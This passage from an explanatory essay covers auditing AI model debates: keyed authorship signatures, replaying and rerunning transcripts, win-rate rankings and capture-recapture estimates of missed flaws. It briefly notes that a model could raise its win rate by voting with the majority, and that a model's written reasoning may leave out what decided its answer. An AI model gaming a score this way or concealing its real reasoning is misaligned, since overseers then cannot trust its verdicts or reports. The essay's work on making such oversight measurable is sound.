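2. Before the model picks its next word, a program uses the key and the last few words to shuffle the vocabulary. It applies the pattern and then undoes the shuffle, so the pattern favours different words in different contexts.
3. An auditor who has all the keys later scores each word of the text against each key and averages the scores over a sliding window.
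4. When the lead of the best-matching model over the next best changes sharply, the auditor marks a boundary. Each segment between boundaries goes to the model that matches it best.

The method works on tokens, not whole words. To test it, Nian and colleagues removed speakers' names from logged conversations and scrambled the boundaries between turns. They report that the method still attributed segments accurately and that the signatures did not reduce the quality of the text.

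The method works better on longer passages, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a key favours half of the vocabulary at each step, and this raises the share of favoured words from 50% to 60%. In a 200-word passage, the auditor would expect 120 favoured words instead of 100. The standard deviation is about 7, so chance would rarely produce a difference that large. In a 20-word sentence, the auditor would expect 12 instead of 10. The standard deviation is about 2.2, so chance would often produce that difference. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding out who changed "connections" to "households" in one sentence.

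Authorship tracing also requires every model to use its key while it writes, and Nian and colleagues assume that the people running the models do this honestly. These people also need control over the probabilities of individual words, which most services that rent out models don't provide. Even then, the auditor can tell only which model wrote the remaining text, not whether that text survived a challenge. If a critic got the 34% figure removed, the final summary contains neither the figure nor the objection.

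### Replaying a transcript and rerunning a debate

A reader can replay a debate from its saved record by reading the turns in order, recounting the votes and working out each claim's status, whereas rerunning it means calling the models again with the same inputs. *Agent Council* (2026) describes a tool in which several models, each with its own command, discuss software design. The tool saves the models' first opinions, their reviews of one another and the final verdict in separate files, so a reader can see the opinion each model gave before reading the others'.

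A replay should give the same result every time. If it doesn't, the published result doesn't follow from the record, as with Opper's reported majority, which was a 3–3 tie. Replaying takes almost no compute and still works after a provider has withdrawn the models. But it can't show whether the claim would survive a second debate.

Rerunning a debate can show how reliable its verdict is, though the result will vary. Models generate text partly at random, providers update them, and a web search may return different pages. If a claim passes the first debate and fails the second, the evidence for it hasn't changed, but the first verdict was less reliable than it looked. One rerun is weak evidence either way. Even if a claim passes ten reruns out of ten, its true chance of failing could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Reruns with the same models also repeat any error that those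 models share.

Readers need to know what changed between runs. The *Agent Council* command for rerunning a question uses the current state of the software project, so a new verdict may reflect new code. In an experiment described on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, six model personas debated a policy question and voted in secret. The author then replaced two of them, a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, with a Kantian and a legal specialist, and ran the debate again. This is a sensible way to test how membership affects the outcome, but with only one debate per panel, a difference could also be due to chance.

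A saved transcript also lets readers rerun only the judge. They can give the same exchange to a different judge, or to the same judge with the sides in reverse order. If the verdict changes, the judging caused the change, because the debaters' words are the same.

### Records without an answer key

A complete record can confirm what the models concluded but not whether they were right. Opper ranks models by "win rate", which is how often a model's final vote matched the option its panel settled on. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 89.4%. The figure doesn't measure accuracy because, as Opper explains, the questions have no correct answer on record. A model could raise its win rate by voting for whatever most of the others had chosen.

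In a 2026 study, Kesana had a debate system of four models consider whether it deserved to be called truth-seeking. The twelve runs, spread over three days, used different styles of debate and different kinds of adversarial pressure. Kesana reports that four findings held in every condition, including that confidence scores are unjustified unless someone has calibrated them against known answers, and that rewarding models for agreeing turns their shared biases into false confidence.

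Both findings are plausible, but the twelve transcripts add little to the case for them. A confidence of 90% is justified if about 90 out of 100 such statements are true, and nobody can check that without knowing which ones are true. This follows from the meaning of calibration, so the debates aren't needed to show it. The runs can show that the models kept reaching the same conclusions, but as the second finding implies, models that learned from similar data might do so even if the conclusions were wrong.

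Kesana also found that the models stopped arguing about anything the prompt presented as already established, which further weakens the evidence. If later runs received the findings of earlier ones in this way, their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. Publishing the prompts for all twelve runs would let readers check whether they did. Testing the study's eleven falsifiable predictions would provide better evidence than more debates on the same question.

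### Estimating how many flaws a debate missed

One way to estimate how many unsupported claims a debate missed is to plant some in the text beforehand. Someone who takes no part in the debate inserts them and keeps a list. If the debate exposes 12 of 20 planted claims, the estimated catch rate is 60%. If it also exposes 9 unsupported claims that were already in the text, there were probably about 9 / 0.6 = 15 of those, and about 6 remain.

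If a debate exposes 12 of 20 planted claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 60 exposed out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The organizer can publish a hash of the list of planted claims before the debate and the list afterwards, which shows that nobody changed the list to improve the result. The planted claims must also be removed from the text before anyone relies on it.

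The main difficulty is making planted errors resemble real ones. Inventing a figure is easier than writing a subtle overgeneralization, so planted errors tend to be too easy to find. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's experiment on contracts, debate nearly halved the number of invented clauses but left the number of misstated ones almost unchanged. Suppose a debate catches 80% of invented claims and 20% of misstated ones. If the planted errors are half of each kind, the estimated catch rate is 50%, but if four out of five real errors are misstatements, the true rate is only 32%. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of error avoids this problem.

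The second method, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For a text, two challengers examine the same claims separately. Suppose one finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second challenger found 4 of the first one's 10 flaws, so it seems to find about 40% of all flaws. Its 8 flaws are then about 40% of the total, which gives

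total flaws ≈ (10 × 8) / 4 = 20.

Together they found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws out of an estimated 20, so about 6 remain unfound and their joint catch rate is about 70%. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If they had found 3 flaws in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be about 27, with 12 unfound. If they had found 5 in common, it would be 16, with 3 unfound.

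This calculation assumes that the challengers' successes are independent. In practice, some flaws are easy for both to find and others hard for both, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a text has 30 flaws. Each challenger has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each finds 10 flaws, 6.6 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 15, half the true number. By that estimate, only about 2 flaws remain unfound, but the actual number is nearly 17.

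Copies of one model are especially unsuitable as the two challengers. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between the errors in repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge, and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. If two copies find the same 10 flaws, the formula gives a total of 10, which implies that none remain. Using different models helps, but they often miss the same flaws too, as the evidence on correlated errors showed, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

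False alarms raise the estimate. If each challenger in the first example also raised 4 unfounded objections, all of them different, the formula would give (14 × 12) / 4 = 42 flaws instead of 20, so someone has to confirm the objections before counting them. The transcript also has to include each challenger's first list, made before it saw the other's, because a list made after discussion would include flaws taken from the other challenger.

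The two methods can check each other. If two challengers together find 12 of 20 planted errors, but the capture-recapture estimate is that they find 90% of real ones, the challengers probably miss the same kinds of errors, or the planted errors are harder to find than the real ones.

### Unwritten reasoning and length

Publishing a debater's private reasoning along with its turns is useful, but it may not fully explain how the model reached its conclusions. A model may solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, and the reasoning it does write may leave out what decided the answer.

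A model's unwritten reasoning matters less when the model quotes a source than when it concedes or stays silent. If Model 1 quotes the permit table in defence of claim 1, a reader can check whether the table contains the figure, regardless of why the model quoted it. When a model concedes or stays silent, the transcript may not show whether the model checked the source, so a reader has to rely on how the same model performed on planted errors.

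Readers may also mistake a long transcript for a rigorous one. *Stateless* has about 19,000 words, most of which don't test any claim against a source. In one experiment, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did not make judges meaningfully more accurate than consultancy did, and that judges did just as well without seeing any of the speeches. In their study with Goyal, a critic's first statement often helped, but the rebuttals made the transcript longer without measurably improving accuracy.

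An organizer can discourage this mistake by putting the ledger before the transcript and linking each entry to the turns that decided it. It also helps to state how many claims faced a specific challenge and how many of those challenges led a debater to produce new evidence. For the summary of solar power in the coastal town, the organizer would report that five of the six original claims faced a challenge and one of them survived.
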